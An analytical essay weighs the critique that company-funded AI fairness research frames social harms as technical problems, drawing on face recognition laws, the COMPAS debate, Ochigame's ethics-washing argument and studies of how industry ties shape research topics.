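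All research leaves things out, including sociology, and *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan et al., 2025) points out that institutions rely on abstraction too. A critic therefore has to show that what a fairness paper leaves out would change its answer, as it would in the bail example. A program that accurately predicts outcomes in an unequal society can help keep that society unequal. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) draws on sociology to argue that work on biased systems needs an account of how society reproduces inequality.

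In a 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing can't solve a social problem like bias on its own, and that success might even do damage by improving tools of surveillance. They also argued that the effort distracts people from asking whether companies should build these systems and collect the data at all. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, Powles similarly complained that the discussion up to then had not touched on Google, Apple, Facebook or Amazon.

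### An invented face recognition system

Suppose a police force uses a program to scan faces in the street and compare them with a list of wanted people. In a month it scans 10,000 people from each of two groups, none of whom is on the list. The program wrongly matches 1% of group A and 0.1% of group B. Researchers expose the disparity, and the manufacturer retrains the program until both rates are 0.1%. This reassures the police, who then use the program twenty times as often.

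| Stage | Scans per group | False matches, group A | False matches, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Error rates equalised | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Twenty times the use | 200,000 | 200 | 200 |

By the usual measure, the program in the last row is as fair as the one in the second row. But group A now has twice as many false matches as before the repair, and group B has twenty times as many. Group A is worse off than before the repair once use grows more than tenfold. Any growth in use leaves group B worse off, because the repair did not help it.

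The table assumes that the repair caused the system to grow. If the police were going to expand it anyway, the original program would have produced 2,000 false matches in group A, and the repair spared 1,800 people a wrongful match. Powles and Nissenbaum's worry about success therefore depends on whether the repair leads police forces to expand the system and budget for it, which no fairness metric can measure.

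False matches are only one of the possible harms, because the police could use even a perfectly accurate program to list everyone at a demonstration. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) recounts Nabil Hassein's early point that equalising the accuracy of face recognition is a different project from restricting its use by the police. The paper also cites Kevin Haggerty, who noticed the same problem in arguments about surveillance cameras. Opponents kept saying that the cameras didn't work, and he wondered whether they would be thrilled if the cameras worked.

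### Privacy from whom?

A company can protect people's data from outsiders, or it can limit what it does with the data itself. Engineers have excellent tools for the first job. Encryption stops a thief from reading a message on its way to the company's servers. *Differential privacy* lets a company publish statistics without revealing much about any one person in them, and it has an exact definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. For every set S of possible results, the publishing method M must satisfy

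Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including one person's records can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%. The company usually achieves this by adding random noise to the figures.

A company can satisfy the inequality for everything it publishes while keeping every original record and using each person's record to decide which advertisements they see. The definition limits only what readers can learn from the published statistics. The mathematics is sound, but a researcher who treats a small ε as privacy itself has addressed only the complaint about what outsiders can learn. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook similarly reduced the data that outside developers could see but kept using it to sell advertising.

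Technical work can restrain the company too. End-to-end encryption makes a message unreadable even to the firm that carries it, and a phone can add the random noise before it sends any data. In 2022, Whittaker, the critic of academic dependence on Big Tech, became president of the foundation behind Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. However, a firm that earns its money from the data has little reason to block its own access to it.

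### Fixes that worked

Some technical fixes have worked very well. Ralph Nader, the car safety campaigner, wrote to Weinberg in 1966 that such remedies "have been with us for years", and Johnston quotes his examples of the automatic railway coupler, the stairway railing and the machine guard. Before automatic couplers, American railway workers stood between wagons to join them, and many lost fingers or were killed. The coupler protected workers more than better training could have, because they no longer had to stand there.

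Car theft is a harder case for the critics, because it is plainly a social problem, yet a technical measure reduced it without reforming the thieves. From 1998, European rules required new cars to have an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that this cut the risk of car theft in the Netherlands by about half over the following decade, even allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. The nearest equivalent in computing is spam. Laws against it achieved little, while filters keep most of it out of people's inboxes.

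In these cases hardly anyone disputed the activity itself. People wanted to run trains, own cars and send email, and engineers could measure something very close to the harm, such as crushed hands or stolen cars. Face recognition is different because people disagree about whether the police should scan crowds at all, and the gap in error rates is only one of the objections. The criticism of technical fixes is strongest where the activity itself is in dispute, and critics could explain this more clearly. In *The Moral (Un)Desirability of New Biomedical Technologies as Potential Techno‐Fixes*, van Kempen, de Vries and de Graeff say the argument against such fixes is also underdeveloped in medical ethics, and they test it on stem cell therapy.

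Legislators also deserve much of the credit, since Congress required automatic couplers in 1893 and Europe required the immobilisers. Contrary to the usual criticism, a technical framing can be the one an industry least wants. Car makers preferred to talk about careless drivers, while Nader campaigned to have road deaths treated as a fault in the car. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966. Social media companies are more like the car makers if they have favoured research on users, as O'Connor and her co-authors claim.

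### The defence of formal work

Abebe and colleagues accept most of the criticism and reject the idea that technology can "solve" injustice. They still think people who want deep social change should want computing research, for four reasons they call diagnostic, formaliser, rebuttal and synecdoche.

Computing research can diagnose a social harm, measuring it without claiming to fix it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These results helped both people who wanted to repair the technology and people who wanted to get rid of it. Microsoft and IBM improved their programs in response, as critics of technical fixes would predict. Abebe and colleagues also credit the study, along with later research and campaigning,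 with helping to bring about government limits on face recognition, and several American cities have banned its use by the police.

Writing a goal as mathematics can also expose a political choice. Suppose a charity can give one subsidy to either of two households. The subsidy would cut the first household's risk of eviction from 60% to 50%, or the second's from 30% to 5%. A charity that wants the fewest evictions should help the second household, while one that wants to help whoever is in most danger should help the first. Both can say they are "helping those in need", and they would not notice that they disagree until someone made them write a formula. Abebe's earlier work on income shocks found that switching between two reasonable goals of this kind can reverse the entire order in which households get help.

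The best argument for formal methods is that they can prove a fix impossible. ProPublica accused COMPAS, a commercial risk score, of bias because its error rates differed by race. Its makers replied that it was equally accurate for each group. Mathematicians then showed that a score generally can't meet both standards. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people rated high risk are later rearrested, as are 20% of those rated low risk, so a rating implies the same chance of rearrest in either group. Suppose also that police rearrest 40% of group A overall and 28% of group B. Then among people who are not rearrested, 33% of group A had been rated high risk, compared with 11% of group B.

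| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| High risk, later rearrested | 300 | 120 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| Low risk, later rearrested | 100 | 160 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 400 | 640 |
| Wrongly rated high risk, as share of those not rearrested | 33% | 11% |

Among people who were never rearrested, those in group A were three times as likely to have the high-risk label. No algorithm can remove the conflict while the groups' rearrest rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly. A reformer can use that result to argue that courts should stop scoring people, or should ask why the rearrest rates differ. The result comes from algorithmic fairness research of the abstract kind that Selbst and colleagues criticize, but it shows the limits of the technical fix more convincingly than an essay could.

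Experts can also say that a proposed technology won't work. When the US immigration enforcement agency wanted software to predict which visa applicants would contribute to society, a group of computing scholars wrote that no method could do it reliably. The agency later dropped the plan.

A "synecdoche" is a part that stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about poverty, but Abebe and colleagues suspect that more people read it because it was framed as a book about algorithms.

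They acknowledge the risks. A diagnostic measure can become a target, as the 80% rule has for employers who meet the ratio and investigate no further. Proof that a system fails may lead someone to improve it when it should be scrapped. A book about welfare algorithms may leave readers angry at the algorithms rather than at welfare policy. Their defence still succeeds against the broad claim that formal work on injustice is a diversion, but it gives much less support to a paper that proposes one more fairness metric without mentioning who will use the system.

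### Decoys

danah boyd and Janet Vertesi, who helped develop the abstraction critique, have since moved to a more radical position. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about the technology act as "decoys" because, while scholars argue about a model's details, companies and investors gather chips, data centres, money and political influence. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, boyd (2026) summarises the position as "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances".

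They name five decoys that people get caught up in: what counts as AI, whether its advance is inevitable, how many jobs it will disrupt, safety, and regulation itself. On jobs, they argue that companies use AI as cover for ordinary restructuring, and that researchers who study how office workers use a chatbot miss the work moving offshore. Decoys also draw people in. When designers invite a community to help shape a system, its members end up working on it without having been asked whether it should be introduced.

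Unlike industrial distraction, a decoy needs no sponsor and no plan. Vertesi and colleagues say that some are deliberate, while well-meaning critics create others.

That breadth makes the argument hard to test. If criticism of a product, public consultation and many forms of regulation all help the industry, then almost any outcome fits the theory. Vertesi and colleagues also assume that attention to technical details comes at the expense of attention to power. That might be true, but they don't measure it, and the face recognition audits seem to have increased attention to power. They say that biased algorithms cause real harm and that they don't want to belittle work on them. Their suggestions include higher taxes on capital gains and stronger antitrust enforcement. Those measures might well reduce the companies' power, but a city council would still have to decide whether the police may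 scan faces.

### Where the framing comes from

Computing researchers would often frame social harms as technical problems even without company funding. Selbst and colleagues trace the habit to training. Students learn that the best code is abstract and portable, and their degree programmes rarely reward them for the social research that would show whether a system works in a real courtroom. Later they have to publish. A new algorithm with a guarantee is recognisable as computing research, but a paper concluding that a court shouldn't use software is much harder to get into a machine learning conference. Researchers also use the data they can get, such as arrest records, because no record exists of who committed crimes without getting caught.

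According to *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), early technical researchers drew on political philosophers such as John Rawls to ask how to classify people fairly, and scholars in the humanities and social sciences took up the questions soon afterwards. Some of the field's narrowness came from discrimination law. Abebe and colleagues point out that fairness researchers borrowed from it the idea that one can achieve fairness by changing how an employer or lender assesses people at the moment of decision. A law with that focus does little about earlier inequalities, such as differences in the schools those people attended.

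Weinberg had the backing of a large government laboratory full of physicists and engineers, not a technology company. He ended his essay by asking Washington to put such laboratories to work on social problems, though he admitted that they were "technologically, not socially oriented" and that this was unfortunate. He still had an indirect link to company money, because Emmanuel Mesthene, with whom he tried out the idea, directed a Harvard programme on technology and society that IBM had paid for.

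Company ties don't reliably produce the framing either. boyd and Solon Barocas, one of Abebe's co-authors, both worked part-time at Microsoft Research when their papers appeared. So finding that a company-funded paper treats a social harm as an engineering problem doesn't show that the money was responsible. The author may have learned to think that way as a student, and the company may have chosen the author for that reason, as industrial selection would predict.

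## The argument that technical framing helps companies avoid regulation

Companies can gain from researchers' habit of treating social harms as engineering problems even if they did nothing to create that habit. Rodrigo Ochigame went further in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), arguing that technology companies, including the founders of the Partnership on AI, had promoted research on ethical AI to avoid laws that would restrict their products. Ochigame, then a doctoral student at MIT, had worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and left when Ito admitted taking money from Jeffrey Epstein. The essay combines argument with testimony and quotes internal emails.

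It distinguishes three ways a government can respond to a technology. It can pass no law and leave companies to follow voluntary principles, it can require technical adjustments that don't cut much into profits, or it can curb or ban the technology's use. The argument then has four premises:

1. Companies will accept no law or a law requiring adjustments, but they oppose a law restricting use.
2. Describing a harm as bias in a tool makes an adjustment look sufficient.
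3. Company money enlarges the research that describes harms this way.
4. That research reaches lawmakers and crowds out restriction.

If all four claims are true, company-funded technical framing weakens or delays restrictive laws. This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere, and Ochigame says the effort succeeded regardless of individual intentions.

### Microsoft in Washington State

Microsoft's lobbying over face recognition in Washington, its home state, is the best evidence for the first premise. In early 2019 the state's legislature was considering a bill, drafted by the American Civil Liberties Union, to stop state and local government using the technology until it met certain conditions, including a report from the state's attorney general showing equal accuracy across skin colours, genders and ages. Microsoft lobbied against this bill and supported one with milder rules,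 according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*. At Davos that January, Joy Buolamwini, who had tested Microsoft's face analysis software for bias, asked the company's president, Brad Smith, about a moratorium on police use, and he declined to support one.

The 2019 debate ended in deadlock, but in March 2020 the legislature passed a different bill, S.B. 6280, with Microsoft as "a key lobbyist", according to GeekWire's *Microsoft president calls Washington state's new facial recognition law significant breakthrough*. The bill's sponsor, Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft between legislative sessions. Under the law, a company that supplies face recognition to a public agency must let outsiders test it for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. An agency that uses it for decisions such as those about housing or jobs must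 ensure that a trained person can overrule the result.

Smith welcomed the law in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, citing Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit as a reason to require testing. He praised legislators for focusing "not just on whether facial recognition should be used, but how". The ACLU of Washington, which had supported two moratorium bills, instead wanted the people most affected to decide "if, and not just how" agencies used the technology.

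The law does restrict some uses. Agencies may track someone persistently or identify people in real time only with a warrant or court order, or in an emergency. Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020) overstated this restriction by describing it as limiting the technology to evidence of serious crimes gathered under a search warrant. As the ACLU pointed out, the warrant rule does not cover identifying people later from a recording. But Microsoft accepted limits on surveillance that go beyond a technical adjustment, so Ochigame's three categories are slightly too simple.

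Ochigame suggests that a large company may prefer a mild law to no law, because it can afford compliance staff that smaller rivals can't. Smith's explanation was that customers can't choose the better product unless somebody tests the products. Both explanations could be true. But Axon, which makes police body cameras, opposed even the milder 2019 bill.

Lawmakers in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota then considered bills with nearly the same wording on human review, again under pressure from Microsoft, according to Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US*. Academics had been calling for human oversight of AI for years, so in this case a research idea did reach legislators. But Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human oversight at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quartz that a human reviewer guarantees nothing, and that often the decision shouldn't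 be based on a face at all.

### The Partnership on AI and California's bail law

Ochigame's main example of technical framing comes from a California law on pretrial detention. S.B. 10, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in 2018, abolished cash bail and required courts to use risk scores when deciding whom to jail before trial. It also required the state's Judicial Council to address bias in the scoring tools.

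That November, the Partnership on AI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Council. Ochigame and three colleagues at the Media Lab, which was a member, objected. Their research had led them to oppose the scores, with or without adjustments. One of them told Ito by email that the draft would "validate the use" of risk assessment by treating its faults as technical problems that better data could fix. Ochigame urged the lab to leave the Partnership, but it stayed. Ito privately told a hedge fund billionaire that the members "water down stuff we try to say" against scores that don't work well.

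The published report was tougher than Ochigame's essay suggests. Ochigame credits it with one "meek concession", that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. But Partnership on AI's announcement of the report, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), advised policymakers either to avoid the tools altogether in decisions to incarcerate or to find ways of meeting ten requirements. According to Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten. A court that followed this advice in 2019 would have stopped using scores to detain people.

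The report also says legislatures should compare the scores with other possible reforms, not just with what judges do now. Critics of technical fixes had asked for this comparison. Ochigame still has a point about the report's emphasis, since a list of "minimum requirements" for "responsible deployment" implies that a good enough tool would be acceptable. Some of the Partnership's members worried that somebody would set standards that were easy to meet.

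A more serious weakness of the example, which Ochigame acknowledges, is that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial risk tools, because the market was small and the technology too controversial. Ochigame takes this as the reason they could make a concession. That is plausible, but it also means that the companies had little to lose from a ban, so the case can't be evidence that they were protecting a product. If a weak statement is taken as evidence that the companies got their way, and a strong one as evidence only that they had nothing at stake, no statement could count against the theory. Perhaps they wanted a precedent for governing algorithms through technical standards, but the essay offers no evidence of this.

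The Partnership's work also did not weaken S.B. 10, which was already law when the drafting began. The legislature had passed it despite opposition from groups that wanted bail reform but not this version, including Human Rights Watch (2018), which objected to the risk scores and to the discretion the law gave judges. The bail bond industry then paid for a referendum, and in November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). California kept cash bail, and courts could still use risk scores but did not have to. AI ethics research had no obvious influence on that result.

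### The MIT-Harvard fund

Ochigame's evidence for the third premise centres on the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, based at the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, each promised $10 million. The Knight Foundation promised $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta promised $1 million each.

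Two technology investors supplied almost three-quarters of the money, but no technology company was among the donors. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, and the fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. These connections gave the donors and staff a reason to sympathise with the industry, but gave no company control over the grants.

The first grants funded policy work as well as technical work, so they don't look like an attempt to buy technical research. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists $5.9 million for the two host institutions and $1.7 million for seven other organisations. One of the seven, FAT ML, received money for a conference on "concrete, technical approaches" to fairness and related values. The fund also paid the human rights group Access Now to work with European data protection authorities,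 and Data & Society, a research institute in New York, to study the hidden human labour in AI systems and help create effective regulation.

People with ties to the fund also publicly argued against technical fixes. AI Now, a New York research institute that received a grant, joined a coalition that asked California's Judicial Council to substantially change its proposed rules on risk scores. The coalition's submission, Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, referred the Council to a statement by civil rights groups that courts should not use the scores before trial at all.

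In June 2019, 18 researchers made a similar case in a letter to a court commission in Illinois. *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019) said that technical fixes could not solve the scores' problems and recommended other reforms. It supported this with statistics. For example, in the data used to build one of the tools, 92% of the people it flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime before trial. Ochigame, Ito and Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, were among those who signed. They all wrote in a personal capacity, and staying in the Partnership evidently hadn't stopped Ito from signing.

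Ochigame has more direct evidence of a company's interest in fairness research from a 2017 interview with Cynthia Dwork. She was the lead author of a 2012 paper by Microsoft computer scientists that arguably founded the field of algorithmic fairness. Dwork said that discriminatory advertising had long concerned her personally. By Ochigame's account, she added that Microsoft managers had encouraged the research because the company was building a new advertising system and saw a commercial advantage in one "free of regulatory problems". Microsoft declined to comment. Ochigame believes Dwork's own intentions were honest.

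The interview shows that Microsoft saw commercial value in a mathematical definition of fairness, but not that it wanted to prevent a new law. Discrimination in some kinds of advertising was already illegal, so a system "free of regulatory problems" could be one that obeyed existing law. Dwork and her co-authors were also working inside Microsoft, so we can learn little from this case about what companies get from funding universities.

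Ochigame says that most well-funded work on ethical AI matches the industry's agenda but gives no count of papers or grants to support this, and one person's experience at one laboratory can't establish it. The essay discloses its own awkward tie to the industry through Pierre Omidyar, eBay's founder, who also funds The Intercept. Ochigame took no payment for the essay, according to a funding statement in the reprint edited by Phan and colleagues.

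### Ethics washing

Critics call this *ethics washing*, the use of ethics principles, boards or research to look responsible and put off binding rules. Ben Wagner developed the idea in a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Parviainen quotes his central claim, that "ethics is the new industry self-regulation", in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger described ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019).

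Metzinger's version attributes a purpose to the companies, which outsiders can seldom see, but Ochigame offers some evidence of what insiders thought. In January 2019 Ito met Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind and founding co-chair of the Partnership on AI. According to Ochigame, they discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", although both said they had begun with better intentions. This is good evidence that two people close to the effort were disappointed in it, but it is not an admission that the companies planned it that way.

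Metzinger criticised the Technical University of Munich, among others, for accepting $7.5 million from Facebook for an AI ethics centre. He said nobody believed that Facebook was sincere. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that it had no obligation to the company, and that in ethics "what counts" is the outcome, not the company's motives. Lütge was defending his own funding, but his standard is more useful than Metzinger's, because whether a centre's research helps to pass or block stricter laws matters more than whether Facebook was sincere in funding it.

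Ethics research can also improve a company's reputation even if nobody interferes with the research. Parviainen, building on work by Phan and colleagues, describes companies as buyers in a "virtue economy" and university ethics laboratories as suppliers. The companies value academics partly for their independence. In 2023, for example, $75,000 bought a FAccT sponsor a logo at the venue and spoken thanks at the opening and close of the conference. On this view, even a hostile paper may help the sponsor look open to criticism. But a better reputation benefits a company much less than a weaker law does, and nobody has shown that improved reputations led to weaker laws.

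Elettra Bietti has warned against the opposite mistake, which she calls *ethics bashing*. Some critics who have watched companies use ethics for show dismiss moral philosophy altogether, or treat it as a rival to political action. Bietti replies that ethics is more than the companies' version of it, and is also a way of asking what a more just society would look like. Her warning applies to this dispute because the claim that police should not scan crowds, even with a perfectly accurate program, is a moral claim. People who gave up ethics would have trouble defending it.

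### What happened to the bans

Many lawmakers at first chose to restrict face recognition, although the fourth premise implies that lawmakers who hear a lot about bias will choose adjustments instead. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using it in 2019, citing privacy and civil liberties as well as accuracy, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026). Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans the same year, and Boston, Portland and Minneapolis followed. By May 2021, at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities had limited government use, according to The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021).

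Research on bias helped bring about these laws. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2022), an insurance trade publication, attributes them to studies that found face recognition worked less well on Black people, and to the Black Lives Matter protests. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft also stopped or paused sales of the technology to American police.

The focus on bias also made some of the restrictions easier to reverse. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it. A year later the legislature replaced the ban with an accuracy standard. *VA SB741* (LegiScan, 2022) requires a program to score at least 98% true positives in a test by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Lashrecse Aird, who had led the campaign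 for the ban, told Reuters that the companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans across the country.

This standard illustrates what Ochigame feared. A true-positive rate measures how often a program finds someone who is in the database, not how often it picks out the wrong person, which is the error that gets innocent people arrested. Even a program that treats every group equally can produce more wrongful matches if police use it more. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared the standard to tackling police brutality "by checking the gun isn't racist".

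Virginia's reversal had other causes, however. Crime was rising, and the legislature had passed the original ban without much input from the industry, whose lobbyists came better prepared the next year. The 2022 law also kept some restrictions. It barred real-time surveillance and did not let police use a match as probable cause for a warrant. The likely beneficiaries that Reuters named were Clearview AI, Idemia and Motorola Solutions, none of which is on Abdalla and Abdalla's list of Big Tech companies. And the research that did most to reassure lawmakers came from NIST and the Department of Homeland Security, not from academics with company funding. (Even the government's findings conflicted. The agency that oversees federal contractors reported that spring that major tools failed disproportionately to match African Americans.)

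Virginia was also unusual. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) found that 15 states limited police use of facial recognition by the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022. A state can appear in more than one of the first five rows below.

| Rule for police use of face recognition, end of 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| A match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest | 7 |
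| Only for serious crimes | 6 |
| Notice to defendants | 5 |
| Warrant, probable cause or court order | 4 |
| Testing and accuracy standards | 2 |
| No use with body cameras, and no stronger rule | 3 |

Only Colorado and Virginia had accuracy standards, though Washington is arguably a third because its law also involves testing. Rules on when police may search for a face and what they can do with a match are more common, and police can't satisfy them just by using a more accurate program. If bias research had crowded out limits on use, accuracy standards should be the more common of the two. Among the states that considered bills like Washington's, Maryland eventually passed a law limiting police use of the technology to serious crimes, while California, Idaho and South Dakota are not among the 15. California had banned the technology on body cameras, but its law expired in 2023.

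Supporters of a complete ban on facial recognition have had less success. Vermont, the last state with a nearly total ban, added an exception for child sex crimes in 2021. Some cities still prohibit government use, and New York's legislature and city council both have bills pending, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. Most states with rules have chosen something stricter than a bias test but short of a ban. A warrant requirement, which leaves the product on sale but restricts what the police can do with it, has no obvious place in Ochigame's scheme.

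### The European Union

The European Union went further than any American state. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices, including building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet and, with exceptions, police use of live face recognition in public places. Metzinger had served on an EU panel of 52 experts whose 2019 ethics guidelines he considered "strongly industry-dominated". Binding law still followed, though nobody can say whether it would have come sooner without the guidelines.

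For other systems it classes as high-risk, the Act relies on duties much like the technical adjustments Ochigame describes, such as requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. In July 2026 an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people.

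So Europe kept the bans and postponed the technical adjustments, the opposite of what the fourth premise predicts. This fits the first premise well enough, since under that premise companies are content with no law at all, and the surviving bans affect most of the largest companies little. But a company that wants to postpone technical duties gains nothing from persuading lawmakers that such duties are the right response.

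### Newer evidence on regulatory capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms, in five categories, by which the AI industry influences its regulators. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The two most common categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, and evasion of the law, which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour rules.

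This evidence is mainly about lobbying, public argument and legal conduct as journalists report them, and little of it concerns university research. A count of news stories can't show that a funded paper changed a law, and reporters are more likely to cover a lawsuit than a research grant. The study also found that people most often justified capture by saying that regulation stifles innovation or creates red tape, or that the national interest is at stake. None of these claims depends on treating a harm as bias that engineers can correct. Companies evidently have ways to resist a law besides technical framing, and those may well matter more.

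### Which premises hold

For Microsoft and face recognition, the first premise is well supported, because the company publicly opposed a ban and lobbied for a milder law. The second is sometimes true. Virginia's legislators accepted an accuracy standard in place of a ban, but elsewhere evidence of bias persuaded lawmakers to restrict the technology. Ochigame's testimony makes the third premise plausible but does not establish it. The MIT-Harvard fund is a poor example because many people connected with the fund argued against technical fixes.

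The fourth premise is the weakest. Research on bias plainly reached lawmakers, but there is little sign that it generally kept them from passing restrictions, and in Virginia the reassuring research came from federal agencies. The conclusion that company-funded framing weakens or delays restrictive laws is therefore unproven. Virginia does support the narrower claim that a ban justified mainly by a program's errors is hard to defend once the program improves, but that claim doesn't depend on who paid for the research.

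## Does company funding change which questions are studied?

Company-funded researchers may study different questions from other researchers even if the funding changed nobody's choice of topic. Such a difference has three main explanations. The company may have *redirected* researchers, who took up new topics to win or keep its support. It may have *selected* people who already worked on topics it liked. Or the funding and the topics may have a *common cause*, such as access to the company's data, which brings researchers into contact with the company and also limits what they can study.

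Selection can still shift the balance of topics in a field, as in the industrial selection model, if company funding lets recipients publish more and train more students than their colleagues. It has no such effect if they would have found the same money elsewhere.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers with company funding study how social media users behave, compared with 40 of 100 without it, and that the rest of both groups study how the platforms work. All three explanations fit these numbers, but each would lead us to expect different additional evidence.

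| Explanation | Funded researchers studying users, before the money | After the money | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | 40% | 60% | Recipients change topic, while similar researchers without the money don't |
| Selection | 60% | 60% | Recipients' topics already differed before they applied |
| Common cause (data) | Depends on when they got the data | 60% | Funded and unfunded researchers with the same data study the same topics |

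Access to company data could explain the whole difference between the two groups. Suppose 75% of funded researchers have company data but only 25% of unfunded ones do. If 70% of researchers with data study users, and 30% of those without it, regardless of who funds them, then 60% of funded researchers and 40% of unfunded ones would study users. In that case, replacing every company grant with a public one would not change what researchers study, because the company would still decide which data to release.

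A comparison of professors' research topics before and after company funding has to start before they apply, because a professor who tailors a proposal to a company's call has changed topic before receiving any money.

### Misinformation and platform dynamics

The most direct evidence on research into the companies' own products comes from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who collected 295 research articles about social media. Of these, 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. The team grouped the articles by shared references, since papers that cite many of the same works are probably on the same topic. This produced five clusters of 31 to 82 papers, which they labelled misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour.

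If ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers in each cluster should have one. That was roughly true of mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. But ties were unusually common in research on misinformation sharing and rare in research on platform dynamics. Abstracts in the misinformation cluster tended to describe experiments on people sharing false headlines, while those in the platform cluster used more terms about the structure and dynamics of networks. This pattern fits the same group's earlier argument, in *The risks of industry influence in tech research*, that companies draw attention to users' choices and away from their products.

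The mental health result fits less well with the idea that companies steer academics away from threatening subjects. Research on whether Instagram harms teenagers is about as threatening to Meta as any, so if the idea were right, Meta should have few ties there. Meta might instead support papers on the subject whose findings suit it, but the analysis compares topics, not the findings within them. The clusters are also small. Chance alone could easily move the share of papers with ties by 18 percentage points in either direction in a cluster of 31 papers, and by 11 points in a cluster of 82, so "no difference" in three clusters means only that there was no large difference.

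Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot show that industry funding changed what anyone studied, and that companies may have supported people whose priorities already suited them. They also call research on platform dynamics "underfunded by industry". That claim goes beyond their data, because the most common tie they counted was joint papers, not funding.

All three explanations are plausible. Companies have advertised for research on misinformation, as WhatsApp did in 2018 when it offered social scientists up to $50,000 each. People already working on the subject would apply, and others might switch to it. Data access could also matter, because for years Twitter gave academics cheap or free data on how posts spread, which let them study a platform's dynamics without any relationship with the company. Disciplines may also play a part. Psychologists run many of the best-known experiments,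 while physicists and computer scientists do much of the work on networks, and psychologists may meet different people at Meta than the other two groups do.

The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many papers as the platform cluster, but each paper drew about half as many citations, so the two clusters had similar total academic citations. The misinformation cluster received considerably more public attention in total. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that company support may account for the larger number of misinformation papers. The 2016 US election and the pandemic are at least as likely explanations, since they made false news a popular subject with public funders as well.

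The team recorded the years of each author's ties, so it could narrow this down by checking what those authors were publishing before their first tie.

### Has AI research become narrower?

Critics also claim that companies have steered AI research as a whole. In *Irresponsible AI*, Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) argue that big technology companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft push the field towards ever larger models and general-purpose systems. They point out that seven of the twelve NeurIPS board members in 2025 had company affiliations. These positions give companies a way to influence the field, but the paper reviews earlier literature and has no new data on which topics are studied. The main measurements stop in 2019 or 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

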